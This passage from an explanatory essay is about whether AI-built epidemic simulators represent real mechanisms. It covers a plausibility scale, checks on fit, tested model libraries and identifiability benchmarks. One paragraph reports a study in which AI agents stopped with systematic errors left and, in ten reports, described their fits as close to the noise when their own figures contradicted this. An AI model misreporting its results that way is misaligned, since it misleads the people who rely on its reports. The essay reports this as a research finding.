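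This is a better test than checking for a plausible ordering, because it counts wrong recommendations as errors. However, none of the six simple COVID-19 models is described as including fading immunity, so the test provides little evidence about that omission. In a separate forecasting test, every COVID-19 model had a transmission rate that could change over time, so a low forecast error was weak evidence for any one structure.

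Philosophers of science use the term "phenomenal model" for a model that reproduces a pattern without the process behind it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) sets out a four-level scale built around this idea. A level 0 model is a simulation with no stated target. A level 1 model reproduces a defined pattern. At level 2, the model's makers also state which parts of it stand for which real processes, and at level 3 they have evidence for that claim.

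They use an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks with logarithmic markings can multiply numbers, as a person can, but most people do not multiply that way, so the sticks would be a poor guide to which multiplication problems people find hard.

Zhao and colleagues write about simulated societies of AI agents. In an earlier survey, 22 of 35 studies of these simulations relied mainly on whether the behaviour seemed believable. The scale also fits epidemic models fairly well. A close match to case counts reaches level 1. A flow graph reaches level 2 because it represents people moving from one real condition to another. Level 3 requires evidence about the particular disease, such as how often recovered people catch it again. EPIAGENT's textbook rules are evidence about diseases in general. If an exposed compartment were added to each of the hypothetical city's two models, both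 would satisfy all of those rules, although only one could be right about immunity.

### What better AI can fix

EPIAGENT used GPT-4.1 and smaller OpenAI models of the same period. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so its error rates do not apply to the AI of late 2026. Current systems should make fewer elementary mistakes, such as writing a simulator in which people die of a disease they never caught.

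The mistakes that remain may be harder to see. Datta and colleagues found that without constraints, small language models often wrote incoherent or unstable simulators, while larger ones wrote plausible code with unrealistic parameter values or long-term behaviour. *Position* (2026) argues that in science generally, several mechanisms have always been able to explain the same data, but a language model can turn one of them into a fluent and convincing story with almost no effort.

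Checks on fit remain necessary with newer systems. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) asked AI agents to build and calibrate models of physical systems. The agents succeeded in 80 runs, but in another 39 they stopped while their own data still showed a systematic error, even though the same language model had fitted the data in a different task down to the noise. Ten of the agents' reports described such a fit as close to the noise when their own figures showed otherwise. A simple automatic test of the errors would have caught these cases.

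Standard software can remove other errors. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026), agents operate an established library of epidemic models through an interface designed for them. In a vaccination example, this led to the same qualitative conclusions as letting the agents write their own code to call the library, but took less computation and varied less between runs. A tested library is much less likely to make infected people recover in the wrong order, but the agent, or the person instructing it, still has to choose the compartments. The paper calls for shared benchmarks that define a correct answer.

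Language models also cannot yet replace exact mathematical checks. Jang, Candan and Chowell (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification*, asked them whether perfect data could determine each unknown parameter in an epidemic model, using 88 cases with 696 parameters in total. The language models did better when the researchers renamed the variables in a standard way, although renaming doesn't change the mathematics. Jang and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these judgements to certify a whole model. Symbolic software can settle many such questions exactly.

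Better reasoning cannot make up for a missing measurement. For a well-studied disease, a capable AI system may include fading immunity in its model without being told to, because the literature documents it. In the first months of a new disease that literature does not yet exist, so the system faces the same ambiguity as a human modeller.

But it can explore that ambiguity much faster. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper about wrong models in physics, argues that current AI systems lack a scientist's sense of which explanation is likely to hold up in new conditions, and that they will probably be most useful soon for generating the many ways a model could be wrong, which people rarely have time to work through. For this purpose, the candidates only need to be varied and able to run. In the hypothetical city, a program could write versions with permanent immunity, no immunity and several rates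 of fading, fit them all to the same cases, and run the vaccination campaign in each. Where the versions disagreed, officials would know which data to collect before choosing a policy.
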